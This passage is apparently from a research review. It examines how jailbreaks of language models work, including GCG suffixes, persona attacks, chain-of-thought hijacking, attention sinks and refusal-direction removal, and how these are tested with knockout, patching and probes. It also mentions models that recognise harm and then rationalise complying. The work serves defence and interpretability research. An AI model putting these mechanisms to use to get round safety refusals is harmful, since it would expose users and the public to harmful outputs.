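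The two studies also cover different attacks. Kadali and Papalexakis used mostly persona framing, role play and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, and no GCG or PAIR prompts, so their results can't confirm attention slipping for optimised suffixes. They also skipped parts of a model whose refusal training had been disabled. Skipping selected attention components stopped 61 of 100 jailbreaks, and skipping whole layers stopped 78, which suggests that attention is only part of what the attacks depend on. But incoherent replies counted as stopped attacks, so some of these successes may just reflect damage to the model.

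Comparing successful attacks with failed ones would be more useful than comparing jailbreak prompts with benign ones, because successful and failed attacks both contain attack text. *DeTAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei) uses differences in attention between successful and unsuccessful cases to decide how to modify attention as a defence. Even this comparison doesn't show whether the attention differences cause the outcome, since the weights may differ because the model has already begun to process the two prompts differently.

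### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers debated this kind of inference well before jailbreaks. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the common practice of highlighting the words with the most attention weight as the reason for a prediction. The experiments mainly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, on tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering questions.

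They ranked the words in each text twice, once by attention weight and once by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. Average agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the class, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The deletion ranking usually agreed more with a third ranking, based on gradients, than with the attention ranking.

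They then changed the weights while leaving the text and the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They could also find a very different set of weights that gave almost the same result. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", yet the predicted sentiment was the same. They argued that if both sets lead to the same prediction, the original weights can't show why the network made it.

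Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network learns to calculate attention weights together with everything else, so replacing the weights for one text at a time breaks the link that made them informative. They also argued that attention can be one explanation among several, and that finding another doesn't make the first false.

To test the first point, they trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention. The resulting weights differed less from the originals than the ones found text by text, and were worse than the originals at showing which words mattered. A simple network that saw each word in isolation scored 0.905 out of 1 at classifying film reviews when it used the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about the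 words.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter were convinced by the evidence that attention weights agree only weakly with other importance measures, and they confirmed that alternative weights exist for some tasks. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. Their results support using attention for plausible explanations but give reason for caution about faithful ones. Hu and colleagues need a faithful explanation, because they claim that the loss of attention causes the jailbreak.

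Some of the 2019 criticism doesn't apply to these studies, because they measured the weights the models actually computed. They found the same direction of change across four models and several attacks, which is good evidence that successful attack text tends to take attention away from the request. The attention rate could therefore be a warning sign of an attack, whether or not the change in attention is what makes the attack succeed.

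The weak agreement between attention and deletion is harder to dismiss. Lin and colleagues measure perceived importance by deletion, so their measure and the attention rate could give different results for the same prompt. Both measures decrease for the harmful request under attack, but neither can confirm the other until someone measures both on the same prompts. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why researchers use attention to rank input words when other methods exist for that purpose. For jailbreaks, using attention is reasonable because the claim concerns a mechanism inside the model that includes attention.

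Jain and Wallace also found an exception that favours the diversion explanation. When a network diagnosed diabetes from hospital notes, a few words were strong evidence for a positive diagnosis, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction. A word like "bomb" might play a similar role in a refusal. But attention weights matched the effects of deleting words much more closely in simple networks that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrent networks did worse because the vector at each position already contained information from other words. This is also true of transformers, so the meaning of "bomb" may still have reached the last position even if a later layer gives the word a low weight.

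More recent work extends the dispute to models that generate text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small models without chat training. The weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but the models' predictions did not improve overall. This result doesn't rule out an effect of attention on refusal, because the change was much smaller than the fall in Hu and colleagues' experiment and involved grammatical words in encyclopaedia text.

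Dangal and Shakya also found that inserting commas at clause boundaries disturbed predictions less than inserting random words, and in the largest model it moved the correct word up the ranking. They suggest that a new comma adds a position where the model can do further computation, whereas extra attention to an old comma only reuses what is already there. This may be more relevant to suffixes than their other result, because a GCG suffix adds 60 new positions. The suffix's effect could come from what the model computes at those positions, with the loss of attention to the request as a side effect.

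## Blocking and restoring the flow of attention

If a suffix works by changing what information reaches the model's reply, then interfering with the flow of information from the suffix to the reply should change whether the attack succeeds. Researchers mainly do this with knockout, which blocks attention between two stretches of text but leaves the text in place, and patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. With either method, they can test causes more directly than by examining attention weights, since a weight may change along with the outcome without affecting it.

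Researchers usually knock out a connection by setting the attention scores between the two stretches to minus infinity before softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so the blocked tokens get no weight and the remaining tokens share all of it. In the "pick a lock" example, one added token with a score of 2 reduced the weight on "lock" from 0.67 to 0.40. Knocking out the added token restores the weight on "lock" to 0.67.

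A knockout of this kind removes whatever the added text was contributing and also restores the attention weight that the request had lost. If the attack then fails, either change could be the reason. This matters because Lin and colleagues' diversion explanation covers only a suffix that crowds out information about the request, not one that supplies information of its own that works against refusal.

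*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), which studies a different kind of jailbreak, defines three runs for patching. In the clean run, the model refuses. In the corrupted run, a jailbreak gets it to answer. The patched run repeats the clean run but takes one attention head's activation from the corrupted run. If this moves the model towards answering, that head's output helps the jailbreak work.

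*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* copies activations in the other direction, from the refused prompt into the jailbreak run, and looks for the smallest change that restores the refusal. It uses patching rather than adding a direction because an added vector can push activations outside the range the model normally produces. Each copied activation occurred on a real prompt, although the combination of activations from two runs may never occur on any single prompt.

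Patching also requires matching positions between the two prompts. This is awkward when the request has been rewritten, but easy for the chat-template tokens, which are the same in every prompt.

### Cutting the path from the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues made the fullest use of both methods on jailbreaks, in a paper that appeared in June 2025 and was later published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. They studied GCG suffixes, whose position makes the possible routes easy to list.

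A suffix comes after the request, and positions never attend to later ones, so the suffix doesn't change the vectors at the request's own tokens, such as "build" and "bomb". It can change only what later positions, starting with the chat-template tokens, take from the prompt.

Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the attention from the suffix to the template tokens, and nearly all the attacks failed.

Some of this follows from the design of the transformer. The model computes the first token of its reply at the last template token. If the cut covers every layer and every template token, nothing from the suffix can reach that position, so the model computes the first token almost as it would for the request alone (the suffix still takes up space, so the request is slightly further away). A model that refuses the plain request will then begin to refuse, whatever the suffix. Later tokens in the reply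 are less constrained because they can still attend to the suffix directly.

In a more informative variation on the experiment, the researchers started the reply with an agreeing phrase and made the same cut, and most of the attacks still failed. This test is demanding because an agreeing start can itself be an attack. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model may go on to comply when its reply begins with such words.

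The template tokens must pass on something from the suffix that still matters after the first few words of the reply. If the suffix only got the model to open with agreement, then supplying that opening should have kept the attacks working when the path through the template tokens was cut, but most failed. The tokens of the reply apparently can't make up for the loss by attending to the suffix themselves.

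In the reverse experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues patched activations from successful attacks into failed ones, along the path from the suffix to the template tokens. Most of the failed attacks then worked.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much the patch copies. Copying the entire state of the template tokens would copy the decision to answer along with its causes, and would show little more than that the decision passes through those tokens. Copying only what the template tokens received from the suffix is a more specific test, because they can still receive information from the harmful request in the failed prompt. The model answers anyway, which is good evidence that the suffix's contribution is usually enough to produce a jailbreak.

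Knockout and patching therefore locate the attack well, but they don't show whether the suffix crowds out the request or adds something that opposes refusal, because both effects would travel along the same path.

### How strongly a suffix dominates

To measure the path's strength, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculate the dominance score. Let $y$ be the output of an attention layer at a template token, and let $y_S$ be the part of it that comes from a stretch of text $S$, added up over the tokens in $S$ and the heads in the layer. The score is

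$$D_S = \frac{\langle y_S,\; y \rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors. It is large when the stretch's contribution is long and points the same way as the total.

In a hypothetical two-dimensional example, the suffix contributes the vector (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1). The output is (4, 0), and its squared length is 16. The suffix's score is 12/16, or 0.75, and the score of the rest is 4/16, or 0.25. As with the contributions of single tokens, one score can be negative and another can exceed 1 when two contributions point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

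They compared GCG suffixes with random tokens, harmless text and handwritten jailbreak text. GCG suffixes dominated the template tokens much more strongly than the others. Random and harmless suffixes also add text after the request, so the extra text alone is unlikely to explain this difference. Lin and colleagues' word-deletion experiment had no such controls, and Hu and colleagues had only a partial one.

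The handwritten jailbreaks are harder to fit into a general theory, because they can also get models to answer but their dominance is weaker. Strong dominance therefore seems typical of suffixes from automated search, and people may be able to write a working jailbreak without it.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that more universal GCG suffixes tend to dominate the template tokens more strongly.

The link makes sense mechanically. The larger the suffix's share of what a template token receives, the less the result can depend on the request. A suffix that supplies nearly all of it should therefore work on a request for malware as well as on a request for a weapon.

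The dominance score is calculated from one model's queries, keys and values. Another model calculates these vectors differently and may give the same string no special weight. The score's link with universality is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that diversions are fitted to one model.

### Weakening the strongest contributions

If dominance is what makes these attacks work, then reducing it should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with a defence that requires no training. Promptfoo's *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, an entry in a database of language-model vulnerabilities, summarises the procedure:

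1. Collect the vectors that travel from the tokens of the user's message to the template tokens.
2. Pick the 1% with the highest attention scores.
3. Multiply those vectors by a small factor, such as 0.1.

The defence can be applied without knowing where the request ends and the suffix begins, or whether there is a suffix. On an ordinary prompt, it weakens the strongest contributions from the question.

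The defence at least halved the attacks' success rate while barely reducing the models' usefulness. Cutting all attention from the user's message would stop every attack, but it would also stop the model from reading the question. The defence changed just 1% of the vectors and weakened the attacks far more than it affected anything else, which suggests that GCG suffixes depend on a few unusually strong connections that the model doesn't need for ordinary prompts.

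Suppression shrinks the vectors in a layer after the attention weights have been applied, whereas attention sharpening, Hu and colleagues' defence, changes the weights themselves. Under suppression, the request therefore regains none of its lost weight in that layer, but it can still have much more influence. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the suffix's contribution by 0.1 turns it into (0.3, 0.1). The output becomes (1.3, −0.9), and the share of everything else rises from 25% to 88%.

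So a model can still refuse when it puts little attention weight on the harmful request, provided nothing else drowns the request out. This is a problem for explanations based only on attention weights, including the one Hu and colleagues give. An explanation that defines diversion by contributions remains consistent with the result, because the request's relative contribution does recover. But the result would look the same if the suffix actively suppressed refusal and the defence only weakened that suppression.

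The experiments test only GCG-family attacks on five open models from 2024, most of them small. Promptfoo lists the models as Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and three versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5 and 32 billion). Ben-Tov and colleagues also show that researchers can use the finding to make attacks stronger.

A second group has since found a similar effect with more than one kind of suffix search. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their meaning seems to warrant. The first token of a prompt is a common example, and punctuation marks and template tokens are others. The study found that the tokens of adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too.

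It then found that strengthening those sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening them lowered it by up to 84%. These are relative changes in the best cases, so an attack that worked 20% of the time would work about 75% of the time after a 276% increase. Showing both effects is more convincing than showing a defence alone, because almost any damage to a model can break a fragile attack but would rarely make it work better.

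The result is also a little surprising, since a first token usually contributes very little despite its large attention weight. According to *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, however, the sinks in a suffix change the model's activations along the refusal direction, and these changes add up across layers until little of the refusal signal remains.

### What happens to the refusal signal

Arditi and colleagues had already connected suffixes with the refusal direction in 2024, when they found the direction and examined how one suffix affected it in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small open model. The suffix was universal for that model, meaning that it worked on many requests.

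They chose 128 harmful requests that the model refuses and ran each one three times: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. In each run they measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For comparison, they also ran 128 harmless requests.

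The similarity was high for plain harmful requests and stayed high with a random suffix, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix. The random suffixes were just as long, so the drop must come from the particular tokens in the adversarial suffix.

To find where the drop began, they projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced these heads' contributions, while a random suffix did not. These heads normally attend to the request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended mainly to the suffix.

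This experiment fits the diversion explanation better than any other evidence from attention weights. It tracks the particular heads that support refusal, whereas Hu and colleagues' median treats all heads alike, and it compares the attack with random text of equal length. But it only measures the heads' attention. Forcing that attention back onto the request, without changing anything else, would have tested whether the shift in attention causes the loss of the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues also note that one model and one suffix aren't enough for a full account of the mechanism.

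Yin and colleagues intervened on attention heads, using larger models and more kinds of attack. They started with about 10,000 attack prompts, made with methods that included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and long runs of made-up exchanges. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attack, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B.

About 20 attention heads in each model, most of them in the earliest layers, supported refusal on plain harmful requests but stopped doing so under attack. To imitate an attack, Yin and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests and pushed the outputs of these heads away from refusal.

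| Heads changed | Llama-3-8B answers | Llama-2-7B answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% |
| Eight of the suppressed heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| All the suppressed heads | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| As many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

The random heads are an important control because they show that disturbing 20 of several hundred heads doesn't normally make a model comply. But the intervention writes a signal against refusal directly into the heads' outputs, without changing attention. It therefore shows that losing these heads' support for refusal is enough for a jailbreak, but not how an attack causes that loss. Yin and colleagues don't claim that real attacks work only this way.

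Their analysis of individual tokens is more useful for distinguishing crowding out from opposition. They split each head's output into a part from the request and a part from the attack text, and expressed both relative to the head's usual output on harmless prompts. If a head merely shifted its attention from the request to neutral text, its output should fall to about 0, the level for a harmless prompt. In the suppressed heads, the request's part was close to 0, but the attack text's part was around −1.5 standard deviations, which pushed these heads well below the harmless level.

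Diversion alone doesn't easily explain the extra drop. The researchers chose heads that lost activation under attack, which makes low values more likely, but they didn't require any head to fall below the harmless level. So at least in these heads, the attack text seems to work against refusal as well as draw attention away from the request. The two effects could easily occur together, since a token's value vector affects a head's output only if the token receives attention.

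*From Stories to Features* (2026) provides further evidence about the content a suffix delivers. It labels directions in a model's activations, called features, and measures how strongly each is active. Across models, adding suffixes from a faster version of GCG strengthened features with labels such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure, measured at the last template token. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest increases was in a feature for fulfilling requests written in cipher.

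If a suffix only hid the harmful intent, the representation at the last template token should be more like the one for an innocent request. These labels suggest that the model has instead moved towards producing harmful content. But people chose the labels for these directions, and a direction can respond to things that its label doesn't cover.

### Attack text before the request

When the attack text comes before the request, the request's tokens can attend to it, so the attack can alter how the model represents "build" and "bomb". The template tokens could then attend to the request as usual but receive altered information.

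*Beyond Suffixes* (2026) compared GCG attack text placed before the request with GCG attack text placed after it. Using only successful attacks, it measured the average attention weight per token that the start of the reply placed on the request and on the attack text. When the attack text came after the request, the later layers gave it more attention than the request, consistent with Ben-Tov and colleagues' findings. When the attack text came first, only the earlier layers gave it more attention, and most layers attended mainly to the request. The study reports the same pattern in several models.

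A model can therefore give a harmful answer while most of its layers attend mainly to the harmful request, so low attention to the request just before the reply isn't a general sign of a jailbreak, even within the GCG family. A diversion could still occur in the early layers or at the request's own token positions.

Handwritten jailbreaks also often put their text before the request. Gautam and colleagues tested several, including personas without restrictions and academic role play, on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. They used harmful requests that each model refused on their own, and added harmless instructions as a control. The handwritten text drew attention away from the request, as the diversion explanation predicts, but to the same extent whether the model complied or refused.

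Most studies of attention weights lack this comparison between successful and failed attacks, and its result goes against the explanation. However, Gautam and colleagues measured attention from the positions of the request, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues located the decisive path at the template tokens. An effect confined to the template tokens would therefore not appear in Gautam and colleagues' figures.

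They also intervened on selected heads. Slightly raising or lowering attention scores, or scaling a head's output by a factor between 0.5 and 2, had weak and inconsistent effects, even for heads whose removal mattered. Removing the most important heads reduced compliance much more and barely changed replies to harmless prompts. This may explain why suppression worked for GCG, since multiplying a vector by 0.1 nearly removes it.

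In their main experiment, they tried to restore attention more directly. They fine-tuned models so that the tokens shared with the plain prompt would have the same pattern of attention with the jailbreak text as without it. If the loss of normal attention were the main cause of these jailbreaks, this training should help wherever they succeed. The table shows the attack success rates on ClearHarm, one of three test sets.

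| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 30% |

Attack success roughly halved on the two Gemma models, fell slightly on Llama and the larger Qwen, and rose more than fourfold on the smaller Qwen, which had been the safest of the five. On a test set of jailbreaks from a wider range of sources, the average success rate across the five models rose slightly, from 23% to 25%. Fine-tuning also changes behaviour that the attention target doesn't control, and the result for the smaller Qwen suggests that the training weakened its refusals. Such side effects could also explain part of the improvement on Gemma, so for handwritten attacks the experiment gives the diversion explanation only modest support, on two of the five models.

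## Models that reason before they answer

Most of the experiments so far used models that begin their answer right after the last template token. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens. A marker ends the chain of thought, and the answer follows. Each answer token can attend to the prompt, the chain of thought and any earlier answer tokens.

A model that reasons before it answers can shift its focus after reading the prompt. It might read the harmful words correctly, then lose track of them during long reasoning about something else. It might also return to them, because the reasoning often restates the request in plain words.

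*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu et al., 2026) compared 42 successful and 58 failed attempts on Qwen3-8B. In the successful attempts, harmful words received a smaller share of the model's attention to the prompt and a larger share of its attention to its own reasoning. The smaller share in the prompt fits the idea that the attack diverts the model from the harm. The larger share in the reasoning is harder to reconcile with that idea, since a model that had lost track of the harm should have few harmful words in its reasoning to attend to. But attention was measured from the tokens of the answer, and a harmful answer draws on those words more than a refusal does, so the larger share may be a result of complying.

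### Refusal dilution

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied an attack that gets a model to work through a long harmless puzzle before it deals with the harmful request. On 100 requests, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against four commercial reasoning models from 2025. They attribute this to "refusal dilution", in which the harmless reasoning draws attention away from the request and so weakens the refusal signal.

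They tested this on Qwen3-14B, an open model. They first computed a refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method. Removing the direction raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it reduced the model's answer rate on harmless requests from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore affects refusal in this model. They then measured how far the activation at a prompt's last token lies along this direction, which they called the refusal component.

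The researchers put the same puzzle before harmless requests, plain harmful requests and harmful requests with persona framing. After the model solved the puzzle, they cut tokens from the middle of its reasoning to produce six versions between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens long. As the reasoning grew, the refusal component shrank for both kinds of harmful request, mainly in the late layers, but hardly changed for harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed a similar pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

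Cutting from the middle is a good control because it keeps the final tokens the same at every length. The harmless requests are a weaker control because they produce little refusal signal to begin with, so that signal can't fall much.

The bigger problem is that the experiment measures the refusal signal too early. According to an appendix, it takes the measurement at the last token of the puzzle reasoning, before the model has begun to analyse the request. A weak signal at that point may only mean that the model is still working on a puzzle. To support the explanation, the experiment would have to show that the signal stays weak once the model turns to the request.

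For attention, Zhao and colleagues used a different ratio from Hu and colleagues' attention rate:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} \alpha_t}{\sum_{t \in P} \alpha_t}$$

Here $H$ is the set of tokens in the harmful request, $P$ is the set in the puzzle prompt, and $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token $t$. The ratio fell 17%, from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000.

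This ratio doesn't measure the kind of dilution that the name suggests. If the attention scores stay the same, new reasoning tokens reduce the weights on the request and on the puzzle by the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. The drop must come from an additional shift of attention from the request to the puzzle. That shift is modest, and natural for a model that is solving the puzzle. The published trend also stops at 4,000 tokens, while the refusal measurements run to 47,000.

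To find the heads responsible, they selected 60 in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew. Switching off heads from this set weakened the refusal component more than switching off the same number of random heads, and those in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than later ones. So these heads support the refusal signal. But switching a head off removes everything it contributes, and the experiment measured the signal rather than the rate of refusals. Forcing the heads to attend to the request during long reasoning, and counting refusals, would test the explanation more directly.

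Behavioural evidence on whether longer reasoning makes attacks more successful is mixed. In a pilot study on s1-32B, another open model, 27% of harmful requests succeeded with minimal reasoning, 51% with the usual amount and 80% when the prompt encouraged more. Because the last condition also changed the prompt, longer reasoning may not explain the whole increase. When Zhao and colleagues ran their attack on GPT-5-mini, it succeeded 72% of the time with reasoning effort set to minimal, 76% at low and 68% at high. They point out that this setting may not directly control the length of the reasoning.

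Studies of long prompts suggest that length alone isn't the problem. *LongGuard* (2026) examined guardrails, which are models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Adding irrelevant text drew their attention away from an unsafe passage, but repeating the passage throughout a long input kept their attention on it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that reasoning models handled explicit harmful requests safely nearly as often in very long prompts as in short ones, but much less often when they had to piece the request together from fragments. Neither study had the model generate thousands of tokens about something else, and doing so may matter more than the number of tokens.

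### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal signal through the models' reasoning. Some of the models they studied, including QwQ, Skywork-OR1 and Phi-4-Reasoning, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Others were distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's reasoning. Two of the distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned from DeepSeek-R1 and appear in several of the studies below as R1-7B and R1-8B.

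The researchers trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's activation $h_j$ at position $j$:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^{T} h_j + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $W$ and $b$ are learned during training. They trained the probe on 256 examples, using the activation at the last token of the end-of-reasoning marker. It classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. They then applied it at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

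In the models with poor safety records, the refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, then leveled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. The score dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where the model closes its reasoning, and this drop is called the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff, and in some the score rose at the end. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the cliff was smaller and the model refused more often.

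To find the cause, Yin, Leong and colleagues ran the probe separately on each attention head's output at the cliff. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Removing the top 10% of these refusal suppression heads more than doubled the score, but some of that increase was expected because the heads had been chosen for lowering it. The effect on answers is better evidence, since removing only 3% brought attack success below 10%, from about 30% for plain harmful requests on R1-7B and R1-8B. They warn that removing heads can also damage other abilities and that models may partly compensate for the loss.

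They also tested fine-tuning as a fix. From 40,000 safety-training examples, they chose the 700 with the largest drop between plateau and final score. The table gives attack success rates (%) for plain requests from JailbreakBench and jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak.

| How they chose the examples | Number | R1-8B, plain | R1-7B, plain | R1-8B, jailbreaks | R1-7B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
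| No fine-tuning | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All examples | 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| A safety classifier | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Largest cliff | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the improvement and lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by about one point, compared with two or more for the full set. The table doesn't include a comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the cliff. Safety training often works with little data, so a random 700 might have done nearly as well.

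The timing of the cliff is evidence against the idea that these models answered only because they missed the harm. If they had, the score should have been low throughout, but it was high until the reasoning ended, and the request did not change at that point. The repair also needed very few examples, which suggests that the models already had most of what they needed to refuse.

The meaning of the plateau depends on what the probe detects. The probe was trained to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmless requests that it answered, so, like the directions described earlier, it mixes harm with refusal. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built separate probes for the two in Qwen3-4B. One compared harmful with harmless requests, and the other compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. Harmful and harmless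 requests stayed clearly apart whether or not the model reasoned first. The signals for refusing and answering were separate when reasoning was off, but overlapped inside the reasoning when it was on.

So the plateau may mostly reflect recognition of harm, when the model has not yet committed to refusing. This makes the researchers' term "refusal intention" doubtful, but it strengthens the argument that the model does not fail to recognise harm during the reasoning. The drop becomes harder to interpret, because if the probe mostly detects harm, the closing tokens may be failing to pick up information about harm that is still present in the reasoning. That would be a kind of diversion at the last step.

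Other studies also found that models sometimes registered harm and still complied. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined verbalised "thoughts" from medical models while they read a request and while they wrote the answer. Concern about safety appeared during reading for 11 of 14 requests that the model refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. In six further cases where the model complied, the thoughts contained the same concern but never a refusal. These samples are small. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) uses that term for cases where a model's reasoning explicitly acknowledges that a request is harmful and then finds a justification for helping.

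### The effect of the reasoning text

A model could decide whether to refuse while reading the prompt, and its chain of thought could merely comment on that decision. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this with 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. Each of four models wrote five chains of thought per prompt, and then five answers from each chain. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and detailed compliance.

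If one chain always leads to a score of 0 and another always to 1, the standard deviation is 0 within each chain and 0.5 across all the answers. A large gap between the two figures means the outcome depends on which chain the model wrote.

| Model | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, answers from one chain |
|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
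| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought roughly halved the variation in the R1 models and removed nearly all of it in GPT-OSS-20B. The model is in the same state each time it finishes reading a given prompt, so chains differ because the model samples words at random as it writes. This is strong evidence that the text of the chain affects whether the model refuses.

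To find where in the chain this happens, they took 32 prompts per model whose outcome depended heavily on the chain. They then had R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B rewrite the rest of the reasoning from successive points. In R1-8B, the outcome was often settled by the end of the first sentence. Openings that described someone else asking for something harmful usually led to refusal, while openings that treated the task as the model's own often led to compliance, even though both named the same harm. On one prompt, two such openings gave average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. The wording had a similar effect when they gave R1-8B's openings to R1-7B, which learned from the same larger model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed gradually over the whole chain.

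These openings are evidence against the explanation that adversarial prompts succeed because harmful words are missing. The harmful words appeared in both the prompt and the first sentence of the reasoning, yet whether the model complied or refused still depended on how that sentence framed the task.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed refusal directions from the four models. On 24 prompts that every model had always refused, the average compliance score rose to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and on whether the direction came from the end of the prompt or from the reasoning. Scores on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms, and with one of the directions removed, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish its reasoning about 40% of the time. Removing a direction from ordinary chat models works more reliably and does less damage, but it still reduced the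 refusal rate in each of these four models to about 10% or less on a wider set of 487 test prompts.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for the difference in *Beyond a Single Direction*. They pushed R1-8B's activations away from refusal. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the model's original reasoning and 70% when they deleted it. When the model rewrote its reasoning under the same push, 94% reversed, and the new reasoning kept 48% of that effect after they stopped pushing. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, and an intervention on one has to overcome the other.

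### Collapse at the first reasoning token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the failure at the start of the reasoning, whereas the refusal cliff occurs at the end. They compared R1-7B, R1-8B and a 14-billion-parameter relative with ordinary chat models from the same families. They derived refusal vectors from the chat models and measured how far each model's activations lay along those vectors, averaged over layers.

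A reasoning model and its chat counterpart had partly similar refusal signals while processing a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's signal dropped while the chat model's stayed strong. The gap between the signals widened by 189% of their average size for R1-8B, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 20% for R1-7B.

The drop alone doesn't determine whether a model refuses. Nearly all replies from R1-7B and R1-8B began with a word like "Okay", including those that ended in refusal. R1-8B's signal also dropped noticeably on harmless prompts. R1-7B had by far the smallest drop of the three models, yet it complied with 49% of harmful requests, compared with 37% for R1-8B.

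Interventions at this position still have large effects. Forcing the reasoning to start with the word "Safety" cut attack success to 20% on R1-7B and 4% on R1-8B. That word also sets the topic of the reasoning, so it may work in the same way as the opening sentences above. Adding the refusal vectors at the first token, without any new word, lowered the rates to 15% and 7%. This shows that compliance is sensitive to changes at the start of the reasoning, but a push towards refusal might help even if a collapse there had not caused the compliance.

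The researchers also estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the choice between "Okay" and "Sorry". The harmful words ranked slightly higher in the reasoning models than in the chat models, but instruction words such as "write" outweighed them by a wider margin. Those ranks are hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the model as blinded to the harmful subject. The comparison is also uneven, because they scored words for favouring "Okay" in the reasoning models and for favouring "Sorry" in the chat models.

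*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a related result that is consistent with a failure between reading the request and reasoning about it. After 15 separate rounds of fine-tuning on harmless data, R1-8B separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before at the last token of the request. At the last template token, where the reasoning starts, the separation fell to 60–70% of its original size after training on general instructions, less after training on mathematics, and hardly at all after training on medical questions.

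Yang, Yu and colleagues then trained an artificial token to insert at the start of the reasoning. On R1-8B, it cut attack success from 37% to 2% for plain harmful requests, but only from 62% to 25% for GCG attacks. They suggest that strong jailbreaks act earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful. This would be compatible with the explanation by Lin, Li and colleagues. Plain requests would succeed because the model fails to refuse them, and jailbreaks because it fails to recognize them as harmful. But Yang, Yu and colleagues didn't measure recognition under GCG, and a suffix that suppresses refusal more strongly would produce the same results.

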